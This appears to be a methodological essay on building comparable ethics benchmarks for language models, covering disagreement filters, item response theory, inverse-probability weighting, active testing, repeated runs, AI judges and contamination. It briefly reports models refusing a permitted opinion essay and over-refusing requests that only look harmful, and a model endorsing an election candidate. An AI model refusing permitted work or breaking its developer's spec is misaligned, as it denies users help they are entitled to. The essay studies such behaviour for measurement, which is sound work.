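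A filter for disagreement also misses faults that models share. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count this as a violation because, under the spec, models should present any point on a spectrum of opinion. Readers may disagree with them, but the filter would never have selected the case for review.

### Who settles the dispute?

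The older methods behind disagreement filters all had a way to find out which side was right.

*Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) showed why a learner should ask about cases that divide a committee. Its simplest example is a guessing game in which a teacher has a secret number between 0 and 1, and the learner names numbers and hears whether each is too high or too low. Each committee member holds a random guess that fits all the answers so far, and the learner next asks about a number that half the members consider too high and half too low. With a large committee, this number is the middle of the remaining range, so every answer halves the range. Ten questions shrink it to about a thousandth of its original size, compared with about a sixth, on average, for ten random questions, because many random numbers fall where the learner already knows the answer.

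The method assumes that the teacher always answers correctly and that some learner could match the teacher's rule exactly. A panel of chatbots facing a moral dilemma has no such teacher. Committee members also disagree only because the evidence so far fits more than one answer, so their disagreement shows which questions would be informative. But chatbots can disagree simply because their developers wanted different behaviour.

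*Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* (Wang and Simoncelli, 2008) compared two formulas for rating the quality of a distorted picture, with people as the judges. A program altered a picture to make one formula's rating as high as possible, then as low as possible, while keeping the other formula's rating fixed. If people can easily see which of the two resulting pictures is better, the formula that rated them equal is wrong. The program then swapped the formulas' roles.

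Five people compared 200 pairs of pictures. Some pairs had equal scores under mean squared error, the standard formula, and others had equal scores under structural similarity, its newer rival. The viewers could rank the first kind much more easily, so structural similarity won. But when the distortion was strong, they gave very different answers about the pairs with equal structural similarity scores. Wang and Simoncelli warn that their method can show a formula to be wrong but cannot prove one right, and that both formulas may fail. They recommend it as a complement to tests on a broader range of pictures.

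*Controversial stimuli* shows why the broader tests are needed. Thirty people judged 100 ordinary handwritten digits and 720 images designed to make nine digit-recognition programs disagree. The program that best predicted people's judgments on the whole set did worse than several others on the ordinary digits, so choosing images for disagreement changed which program looked most human.

The models in these studies were meant to predict people's responses, so those responses could, by definition, settle disagreements between the models. Ethics benchmarks need another way to settle them, or need to state that they measure only agreement with people.

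A survey can show which of two models is closer to the people surveyed. This is enough if the aim is to match, say, what nurses consider a breach of confidence, but it doesn't show which model is right. The people also have to agree with one another reasonably well. Golan and colleagues measured how well they could predict each participant's choices from those of the other participants, to see how high a model could be expected to score. If people split 60–40 on a dilemma, a model that sides with the majority will match only 60 per cent of them, and a model that takes the other side hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

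Some moral disagreements depend on facts. If one model warns a patient about mixing two drugs and another doesn't, a pharmacist may be able to settle the matter. A model spec can also settle a disagreement where the spec is clear, at least for one developer's models.

Builders could also adapt Wang and Simoncelli's method by changing one detail of a dilemma until one model switches its answer and the other doesn't, then asking people whether that detail should matter. People who disagree about whether to report a friend for tax fraud may still agree that the friend's nationality is irrelevant. If they do, a model that changes its advice because of the friend's nationality has made a mistake, even though the dilemma itself remains unsettled.

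If no such check is possible, the disagreement is still a fact about the models, but not evidence that either of them is wrong.

### Scenarios that divide models and scenarios that rank them

Exam designers have long preferred questions that separate strong students from weak ones. They can measure this with *item response theory*, a family of statistical models that estimate the properties of the questions and of the people answering them at the same time. The version that matters most here is the two-parameter model, which *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) credits to a 1968 work by Birnbaum:

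P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

For an ethics benchmark, P is the probability that a model gives the response that counts as a pass, such as telling the truth. The model's position on the trait is θ, so a higher θ means a more honest model. The scenario's difficulty, b, is the position at which a model has a 50 per cent chance of passing. Its *discrimination*, a, is how steeply the chance of passing rises around that point.

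Suppose one model is at −0.5 and another at +0.5, and a scenario has difficulty 0. If its discrimination is 2, the models pass it 27 and 73 per cent of the time. If its discrimination is 0.5, they pass it 44 and 56 per cent of the time, and it takes many more answers to tell them apart.

As in the adaptive values test *Raising the Bar*, the information a scenario provides about a model's position is a²P(1 − P). For a model at 0, the steep scenario in this example provides 16 times as much information as the flat one, so 25 steep scenarios can provide as much as 400 flat ones. But for a very honest model at 3, the steep scenario provides only about a quarter as much as the flat one, because the model almost always passes it. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) points out that high discrimination helps mainly when the difficulty is close to the model's position.

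Models can disagree on a scenario that has low discrimination, meaning that it does little to rank them by the trait being measured. Suppose four models, A to D, are ordered from least to most honest. In one scenario C and D tell the truth, and in another B and C do. Both scenarios split the models two against two, so a disagreement filter treats them alike. Only the first helps to rank the models by honesty. In the second, the least and most honest models give the same answer, so something other than honesty probably caused the split. A set chosen only for disagreement can contain many scenarios of the second kind.

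In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested selection by discrimination on 192 models and eight safety benchmarks containing 5,255 items. To avoid overstating the benefit of selection, they picked informative items using three quarters of the models and tested them on the rest, repeating this for 20 random splits. With 25 items chosen to measure how strictly models refuse requests, the typical error was 0.047, compared with 0.062 for random items. For another trait, which they call contextual harm, the chosen items were barely better, with an error of 0.065 compared with 0.067.

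With about ten items, adaptive testing gave errors 18 to 34 per cent lower than random selection on three benchmarks. With 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Careful selection is therefore most useful for very short tests.

Discrimination is hard to estimate from a small panel of models. Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and found the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, these items kept only 28 per cent of their estimated discrimination in the other half. This is the winner's curse again, since the items ranked highest partly by chance. A correction that discouraged extreme estimates raised the figure to 68 per cent. A builder with three or twelve models has far less data to estimate from.

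### Comparing scores from different sets

Raw pass rates can mislead whenever models answer different scenarios, not only in adaptive tests. Assuming a discrimination of 1, a model at position 0 passes about 80 per cent of scenarios with a difficulty of −1.4 and half of those with a difficulty of 0. Item response theory can correct for this by estimating the model's position instead of its pass rate, but only if several conditions hold.

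The two sets need a common scale. If we add 1 to every model's position and every scenario's difficulty, all the probabilities stay the same, so the zero point is arbitrary. We can't compare a score of 1.2 on one test with a score of 1.2 on another unless the tests share some scenarios or some models took both.

Each scenario must also provide separate evidence. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that scores on two items should rise and fall together only because stronger models do better on both. Ten rewrites of one whistleblower story would break this rule, because a model's attitude to that story would count ten times.

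The most demanding condition is that the models keep the same order on every scenario. In the two-parameter model, a language model with a higher θ has a better chance of passing each item. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show that this can fail in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, which analyses the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 reasoning questions. Two of the models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by only seven correct answers in total, but OpenBuddy did better at putting adjectives in order and Smaug did better at logical deduction, so a test with more adjective questions would favour OpenBuddy.

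The reason for such a reversal can be trivial. Two versions of Mistral 7B differed by four correct answers on 250 questions about humorous changes to names. Yet one was about 30 percentage points better when the right answer was option A, and the other was about 35 points better when it was C. Luo and colleagues estimated how much each model gained or lost depending on which option was correct. Removing this effect from the scores moved two models whose totals were only 14 apart hundreds of places in opposite directions.

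An overall safety ranking would similarly depend on how many items of each kind the benchmark's builders kept. Rivera and colleagues found that models that did well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether they answer requests that only look harmful. A single underlying trait explained only 47 per cent of the variation in the models' estimated abilities across the eight benchmarks, while three traits explained 77 per cent. Rankings on an ethics benchmark that mixes honesty, loyalty and caution could easily depend on the mix of items in the same way.

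Finally, the scenarios' estimated difficulty and discrimination must hold for the models being compared. New models may respond differently to old scenarios, and rankings can change when benchmark builders tune scenarios against particular models. If the builders estimate difficulty and discrimination only from scenarios that passed a disagreement filter, they risk mistaking the filter's effects for properties of the scenarios. They can avoid this by estimating both on the whole pool before filtering.

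### Which conclusions a selected set can support

A set of dilemmas selected for disagreement can show that a difference exists. For example, GPT-4.1 recommended Joe Biden to an undecided voter, while Grok 4 recommended Kamala Harris to the same voter. The answer shows that GPT-4.1 could endorse a candidate, no matter how the researchers found the request. To show that two models differ reliably, and not just in one run, the researchers only have to repeat the request.

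The set can also help explain why models disagree, if the builders keep some scenarios on which the models agreed. Two thirds of the requests that Zhang and colleagues set out to generate had users who had already made up their minds. If two thirds of the divisive requests also had such users, that would suggest that pushiness makes no difference, although someone who saw only the divisive requests might think that pushy users cause disagreement.

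Ranking models is possible in narrower circumstances. The scenarios must measure one trait, and there must be a defensible way to decide which responses show more of it. The order should also hold for new answers and for scenarios that the builders did not select by disagreement. Golan and colleagues could rank their models because they could check each disagreement against people's choices. But the size of the gaps between models resulted from the selection. When the researchers altered sentences to divide the models further, the simplest models scored far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, although at least one of them had done quite well on random pairs.

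A set of scenarios selected for disagreement cannot show how often models disagree, how far apart they typically are, or how often they fail. If OpenAI fixed its spec so that its models passed every divisive scenario in Zhang and colleagues' set, it still wouldn't know whether it had prevented a tenth of the failures users encounter or a thousandth.

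## How should a comparable ethics test set be built?

Builders can measure how often models differ and also collect dilemmas that divide them if they keep a random core set of scenarios for the estimates and a separate set chosen for disagreement. Most of the decisions this requires are easy to make at the start, but builders can't make them after discarding scenarios.

### Write down the claim

A benchmark's builders should begin by writing the sentence they hope to publish, such as "When people ask these two assistants for personal advice that involves a conflict of values, the assistants recommend different actions in X per cent of cases." Unlike "Models differ on ethics", this sentence specifies the target population, the models and the measure.

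The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, also tells evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring and to acknowledge what they leave out (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that about 78 per cent defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Builders of an ethics test can hardly avoid contested terms such as "harm", but they can state which definition they use.

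Once researchers have made their claim precise, they may find that the available scenarios don't fit it. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 54 per cent used artificial dilemmas and only 20 per cent used real-world cases. In nearly all the papers, someone had already picked out the morally relevant facts for the model. A real user who wants help with a resignation letter may mention only in passing that their remaining colleagues use unsafe equipment. One model may notice this and another may not, but researchers won't see that difference if they test both with a dilemma that states the conflict between loyalty and safety outright.

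### Draw a random core set

The core set should be a random sample from the target population, drawn before any model answers the items. This is unusual: Bean and colleagues found that 17.1 per cent of benchmarks used any random sampling, and 7 per cent used only random sampling. Another 12.3 per cent relied entirely on data that were easy to get. A further finding was that 46.2 per cent used a rule to select at least some items from a larger set, and a disagreement filter is one such rule.

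Finding real cases takes the most work. The WildChat sample had 23 value conflicts in 10,000 conversations. At that rate, builders would have to search about 217,000 conversations to find 500 conflicts. A language model can do most of the searching, but it will miss some conflicts, so people should also read a random sample of the conversations it rejects.

The number of scenarios depends on the precision the builders need. If two models differ on 10 per cent of the population, a random set of 100 scenarios gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. With 400 scenarios it is about 3 points, and with 1,600 it is about 1.5.

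Even a large random set can miss rare and serious situations. If one request in a thousand comes from someone in danger, a set of 400 has a two in three chance of containing no such request. Builders can divide the requests into groups and sample the rare group more heavily, provided they correct for the oversampling when they calculate the average.

If builders can't get real requests, they can draw the core set at random from scenarios they have written. They should then state that the result describes that pool.

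### Choose divisive scenarios separately, and reweight

The builders can now look for dilemmas that divide models. Suppose they put 1,000 scenarios to a cheap screening panel, and the panel's answers suggest low disagreement on 900 and high disagreement on 100. They draw 50 scenarios at random from each group and put them to the two models they want to compare. The models disagree on 2 of the 50 from the low group and 40 of the 50 from the high group.

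The raw rate is 42 disagreements in 100 scenarios, or 42 per cent. But the high group supplied half of the tested scenarios and makes up only a tenth of the pool. Giving each group its proper share produces a very different figure:

0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 80% = 3.6% + 8% = 11.6%

Weighting each tested scenario by the number of scenarios it represents gives the same estimate. In the low group, 50 scenarios represent 900, so each represents 18. In the high group, each represents 2. The estimated number of disagreements in the pool is 2 × 18 + 40 × 2 = 116, or 11.6 per cent of 1,000.

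Statisticians call this *inverse-probability weighting*. Each tested scenario counts in proportion to 1 divided by its chance of selection:

estimated rate = (1/N) × sum of (y / π)

N is the size of the pool, and π is the scenario's chance of selection, here 50/900 or 50/100. The outcome y is 1 if the models disagree and 0 if they agree. The method is right on average because a scenario with a 1 in 18 chance of selection counts 18 times when it is selected, which makes up for the 17 times in 18 that it is left out. The same weights work for other averages, such as how often each model refuses.

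The estimate of 11.6 per cent has a standard error of about 2.5 points, compared with 3.0 for 100 scenarios drawn at random from the whole pool. The builders also get 42 disagreements to study instead of about 12. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the low group, where one more disagreement would raise the estimate by 1.8 points, compared with 0.2 in the high group. If the builders cared only about the estimate, they could reduce the standard error to about 2.0 points by testing about 81 scenarios from the low group and 19 from the high group.

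Inaccurate screening makes the weighted estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Suppose two other models also disagree on 11.6 per cent of the pool, but their disagreements are unrelated to the screening panel's. The standard error then rises to about 4.0 points, which is worse than that of a plain random sample.

### Correct for scenarios chosen one at a time

In the example, the builders fix every scenario's chance of selection before testing starts. They can also choose each scenario based on earlier results, which makes the weights harder to calculate.

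Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, worked out suitable weights for machine learning programs that choose their own training examples. If the pool has N scenarios and the builders plan to test M of them, the scenario they pick in position m gets the weight

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1]

Here q is the chance of picking this scenario next. The estimated rate is the average of v × y over the M tested scenarios.

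Suppose the builders test 100 scenarios from a pool of 1,000. If they choose the first at random, q is 1/1,000 and the scenario's weight is exactly 1. If they made that scenario five times as likely to be chosen as it would be at random, its weight is about 0.28. If they made it half as likely, its weight is about 1.9. If they test the entire pool, M equals N and every weight is 1, because no scenario is left out and there is no selection bias to correct.

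Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues applied these weights to testing in *Active Testing* (2021). A separate program, the surrogate, predicts how badly the tested model will do on each remaining item. The method then draws the next item at random, giving higher chances to items with larger predicted errors. For an ethics benchmark, the surrogate would predict how likely two models are to disagree.

On two collections of photographs, this method needed about a quarter as many labelled items as random sampling for the same precision, and on a harder collection about half as many. Without the weights, the results clearly overstated the model's errors. The choice of surrogate also mattered. In one experiment with little training data, Kossen and colleagues used the tested model's own uncertainty to choose items, and did worse than random sampling. Builders of an ethics test should therefore be wary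 of choosing dilemmas by the tested models' own uncertainty.

The method now takes less computation to use with language models. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, found that the surrogate can be smaller than the tested model and needs no updating during the test. Having fewer answers to score matters most when experts read every one. If a program can score the answers, a larger random set is simpler and probably good enough.

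Correcting selection bias with weights isn't always useful in training. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) explains that the bias from active learning can partly cancel the error from fitting the training examples too closely. A benchmark score has no such error to offset the bias, so builders should always apply the weights.

### Know when weighting cannot help

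All these methods require every scenario in the pool to have some chance of selection. If the builders in the example had tested only the high group, the other 900 scenarios would have had no chance, and weighting the results could not have made up for their absence.

According to Farquhar and colleagues, the weighted estimate falls short by exactly the total disagreement on the excluded scenarios divided by the size of the pool. If the excluded 900 contain 36 disagreements, the estimate is 8 per cent instead of 11.6. The builders can't calculate this shortfall, because they have no results for the excluded scenarios. From the high group alone, they could conclude only that the rate for the pool lies between about 8 and 98 per cent.

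A disagreement filter with a strict threshold gives even a scenario just below the threshold no chance of selection. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing most items by the preferred rule but picking a fixed share at random from the whole pool. With one random pick in ten, every scenario has some chance. But when 100 scenarios are chosen from 1,000 this way, one that was unlikely to be selected can get a weight of about 9, so a few surprising results can move the estimate a lot.

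Weighting the models' answers using the chance that a dilemma was selected cannot correct for rewriting the dilemma afterwards. Even if the builders know that chance for the original, the models answered a new text that was never in the pool.

Builders who want to use refinement rounds can start with a random sample of dilemmas and report results for both the original and rewritten versions. If 10 of 100 random dilemmas divided the models before rewriting and 45 did afterwards, readers can see how much the rewriting increased disagreement, but only the original 10 per cent estimates how often dilemmas in the pool divide the models.

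Weights also can't repair a pool that does not resemble the target population.

### Use different models to choose and to compare

Test builders should choose divisive scenarios with one panel of models and report results on other models, because panel members can look more extreme than models outside the panel with equally strong leanings. Where possible, the two groups should have no developer in common, since models from the same developer may respond to a wording in similar ways.

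This is inconvenient because the leading models are the most useful panel members, and everyone wants results for them too. One solution is to split the developers into two groups. The builders use models from the first group to select half of the divisive scenarios, and report results on that half only for models from the second group. They then swap the groups for the other half. This tests each model fairly, but models from different groups face different divisive scenarios, so their scores on those scenarios are not directly comparable. Scores on the core set are, because no model was used to select it.

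### Freeze the set before the final runs

Builders make many small choices after the scenarios are written, such as adjusting instructions, rewriting the judge's scoring guide and removing items that seem broken. If they can see how each choice affects the final comparison, they may favour the version with the most striking result, even without meaning to.

The International Network recommends splitting the data into three parts: 2 to 5 items for early experiments, 70 to 80 per cent of the rest for tuning, and 20 to 30 per cent for the results. Evaluators should not look at the last part until they finish tuning. The Network calls failing to keep tuning and final data apart one of the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and builders with thousands of scenarios can tune on a few hundred and keep the rest for the results.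 The Network also considers it best practice to write down and approve the planned analysis before testing.

If builders find a mistake in a scenario after freezing the test set, such as a missing sentence, they should record it and publish the results with and without that scenario. They should not consider which model would benefit when deciding whether to remove it.

### Repeat each scenario

With one answer per model, sampling noise counts as disagreement, and adding scenarios does not remove it.

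Repeated answers make it possible to subtract this variation. Suppose one model chooses option A with probability p and another with probability r. Single answers from the two models differ with probability p(1 − r) + r(1 − p). Two answers from the first model differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two from the second with probability 2r(1 − r). Subtracting the average of these self-disagreement rates from the disagreement between the models leaves

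p + r − 2pr − (p − p² + r − r²) = (p − r)²

The rate at which two models disagree with each other, minus the average rate at which each disagrees with itself, equals the square of the true gap between them, and is zero for identical models. If one model chooses an option 80 per cent of the time and the other chooses it 20 per cent of the time, they disagree with each other 68 per cent of the time and with themselves 32 per cent of the time. The difference is 0.36, or 0.6². Builders can average this difference over all the scenarios. They need only two answers per model for each scenario to estimate it, though more answers make the estimate more precise.

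Experts disagree about how strongly to insist on repeated runs. NIST, the US standards agency, announced its draft guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says the guidance treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers, who run each task five times, want repetition to be a basic requirement. They point out that one system may always fail the same tasks while another with the same average fails unpredictably.

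If an ethics benchmark can collect 1,000 answers per model, asking 1,000 scenarios once usually gives a more precise average than asking 200 scenarios five times. But one answer per scenario isn't enough to distinguish real disagreement from noise. A reasonable compromise is to ask every core scenario at least twice and the divisive ones more often, since readers will want to know whether the models really disagree on each of them.

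### Retest on fresh answers and fresh scenarios

The builders should discard the answers they used to select scenarios, then run the models once more on the selected scenarios and report those results. This removes the part of the apparent disagreement that arose by chance in the first run.

Testing whether a finding extends beyond the scenarios in the set requires other scenarios, because new answers to the same ones can't show this. Builders can set aside a random part of the scenario pool at the start and use it only to check surprising findings. If one model seems unusually willing to break promises, they can test this on the reserved scenarios about promise-keeping. The reserve becomes less useful with each check, because the result may influence what the builders look for next.

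Developers who revise a spec after studying the divisive scenarios also need to test the new model on fresh ones to learn whether users benefit.

### Make the answers comparable

Two models can face the same dilemma under different conditions. One may have longer hidden instructions, more time to reason or a lower temperature. The company that hosts a model can also affect its behaviour, for instance by using a compressed version. The builders should therefore record the exact model version, the host and all settings, and give every model the same prompts.

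One reasonable objection to identical prompts is that an unsuitable prompt may hide a model's ability. For this reason, the International Network allows different prompts when the aim is to find the best a model can do, though it insists on the same graders and scoring rules for every model. The objection is weaker for ethics tests, because builders who adjust the prompt until a model gives its "best" moral answer have already decided what the best answer is. If the claim is about what users experience, the builders should run each product with its usual settings and present the result as a comparison of products rather than of the underlying models.

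Refusals belong in the results. Suppose two models face 1,000 core scenarios:

| Outcome | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Both answer and choose the same action | 830 |
| Both answer and choose different actions | 60 |
| One answers and the other refuses | 90 |
| Both refuse | 20 |

The disagreement rate is 6.7 per cent if the builders leave out every scenario with a refusal (60/890), and 15 per cent if they count a refusal as a different response (150/1,000). Both figures are defensible, and readers can choose between them using the full table. The table also shows that these two models differ more often over whether to answer than over what to recommend.

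The judge model should not come from a developer whose models are in the comparison. If no suitable outsider exists, the builders can use several judges and publish each one's scores. They should also hide the models' names. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) studied judges that score answers in batches, with a statistical model that lets each verdict depend on the ones just before it. When the researchers shuffled the answers into 100 new batches, 34 of the 36 patterns they checked in successive verdicts fell within the statistical model's predicted ranges. A judge's verdict on an answer may therefore depend partly on its neighbours in the batch, so builders should score the answers in several random orders and average the results.

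People should check a random sample of the judge's decisions, which the builders can use to correct the total. Suppose a judge finds disagreement in 15 per cent of 1,000 pairs of answers. In a random 200 of these pairs, the judge finds disagreement in 16 per cent and human readers find it in 12 per cent. The judge appears to overstate the rate by 4 points, so the corrected estimate is 11 per cent. *Prediction-powered inference*, which the International Network mentions as an option, builds on this idea and also calculates the remaining uncertainty.

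### Treat the scenarios as a sample

A margin of error should reflect how much the result would vary with another random set of scenarios. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* analyses 22 language models and reports wider margins when it treats the questions as a sample from a larger population. Some pairs of models differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the larger population. The builders need the wider margin for the claim about personal advice. Only 16 per cent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used any uncertainty estimate or statistical test to compare results.

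Five answers to each of 200 dilemmas provide a sample of only 200 dilemmas, because repeated answers to the same dilemma are not separate evidence about the population of dilemmas. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) accounts for this with a mixed-effects model, a form of regression that gives each prompt its own baseline. Test builders can handle several versions of one story similarly by giving them a shared baseline.

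Comparing many models also produces false positives. Twelve models form 66 pairs, and if none of the pairs really differs, about three will still pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to its main tests, which sets a stricter standard for significance to limit the share of reported differences that are false. The correction also makes small real differences harder to detect, so builders should decide in advance which comparisons matter most.

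### Link versions with anchor scenarios

Builders will eventually replace scenarios that have leaked into training data or no longer fit what users ask. A new score then reflects both the new model and the new scenarios. *Anchor scenarios*, which stay the same in every version, help separate the two effects.

Suppose a model chooses the honest option in 72 per cent of a benchmark's first version and 70 per cent of its anchors. A year later the developer has withdrawn that model, and its successor scores 64 per cent on the second version and 76 per cent on the anchors. The fall in the overall score suggests that the developer's models have become less honest, but the rise on the anchors suggests that they have become more honest and that the new scenarios bring out fewer honest answers.

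This is convincing only with enough anchors. If the two models give different answers on 20 per cent of the anchors, the 6-point rise has a standard error of about 4.4 points with 100 anchors, so the rise could easily be due to chance. With 400 anchors, the standard error is about 2.2 points. With item response theory, anchors can also put two versions of the test on a common scale, provided the scenarios work the same way for old and new models.

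The anchors should be a random part of the core set. If the builders chose dilemmas because they divided the first panel, later models would tend to look moderate on them. The instructions, scoring guide and judge also have to stay the same. If the judge does change, the builders have to score the old answers again with the new one, which they can do only if they saved those answers. The International Network recommends keeping full records and numbering every version, so that anyone can trace a result to the test that produced it.

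### What to report

Readers can judge the effect of selection if builders publish seven things:

| Report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Size and origin of the pool | To see which situations the results could describe |
| Number of scenarios kept | To calculate the largest possible exaggeration from over-representation |
| Threshold and its units | To repeat the selection and see what level of disagreement it guarantees |
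| Panel, with exact model versions and answers per model | To see which models influenced the test and how much noise it may contain |
| Number of refinement rounds and variants per round | To judge how far the scenarios may have moved from the originals |
| Discarded scenarios, with their scores | To draw a random sample from the full pool |
| Results before and after selection | To see the actual effect |

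The last two are the most valuable, and builders are probably most tempted to leave them out. Storing discarded scenarios costs almost nothing. If running every tested model on the full pool is too expensive, a random sample of a few hundred scenarios is enough for a useful "before" figure.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* does fairly well by this standard. It gives the size of the pool, the number kept, the threshold and the names of the twelve models, and it reports failures to follow the spec on both random and selected scenarios. However, its profiles of the models' values come only from the selected scenarios. Adding profiles for 1,000 random scenarios would fill this gap and require only new judging, since the models had already answered them. *Me, Myself, and π* leaves its units unclear because its appendix doesn't give the base of the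 logarithm.

Current guidance covers much of this list, but not the part about choosing items by disagreement. Bean and colleagues' checklist has eight headings, including a clear definition, representative items, statistical comparison and error analysis. They also ask builders who adapt an older dataset to compare results on the old and new versions, which is close to reporting results before and after selection. None of the eight headings covers items chosen because of how models answered them. A builder could define honesty carefully, check every scenario and publish margins of error, and still report a disagreement rate several times too high.

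The International Network's document has a narrower purpose: it is for people who run existing tests, mostly of ability, and doesn't cover how to build a test or how to measure what models tend to do. Its advice to document every change and its effect on the results would still be a good rule for refinement rounds.

### Publish the scenarios or keep them secret?

Publishing every item makes it harder to keep a test out of training data. Bean and colleagues recommend holding back some items to keep later tests uncontaminated, and the International Network notes that private questions reduce the risk of contamination. Defense One (2026) reports that NIST has a voluntary programme, AI Technology Evaluation, that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. The programme starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it doesn't yet cover ethics.

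Researchers at Princeton University strongly support releasing full transcripts. When they reviewed transcripts from a customer service test, they found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, a pattern the final scores could not have revealed. The case for openness is even stronger for ethics benchmarks, because readers may reject a scenario's framing or a judge's reading of an answer, and they need to see the text to do either.

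Leaked dilemmas can distort results even when they have no right answer to memorize, because a developer can train a model to give bland or consistent answers to them. Public discussion of a scenario may also end up in several models' training data and make their answers more alike.

Builders can publish a random half of the core set and keep the other half private. Critics can then inspect the public scenarios and answers. If a new model's behavior differs between the two halves by more than chance would explain, the public half has probably leaked into its training data. Builders can split the anchors the same way, and can publish private scenarios when they retire them. Until then, outsiders have to trust that nobody has changed the private half. Builders can reduce that need for trust by publishing at the start a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that would no longer match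 if anyone altered a word.
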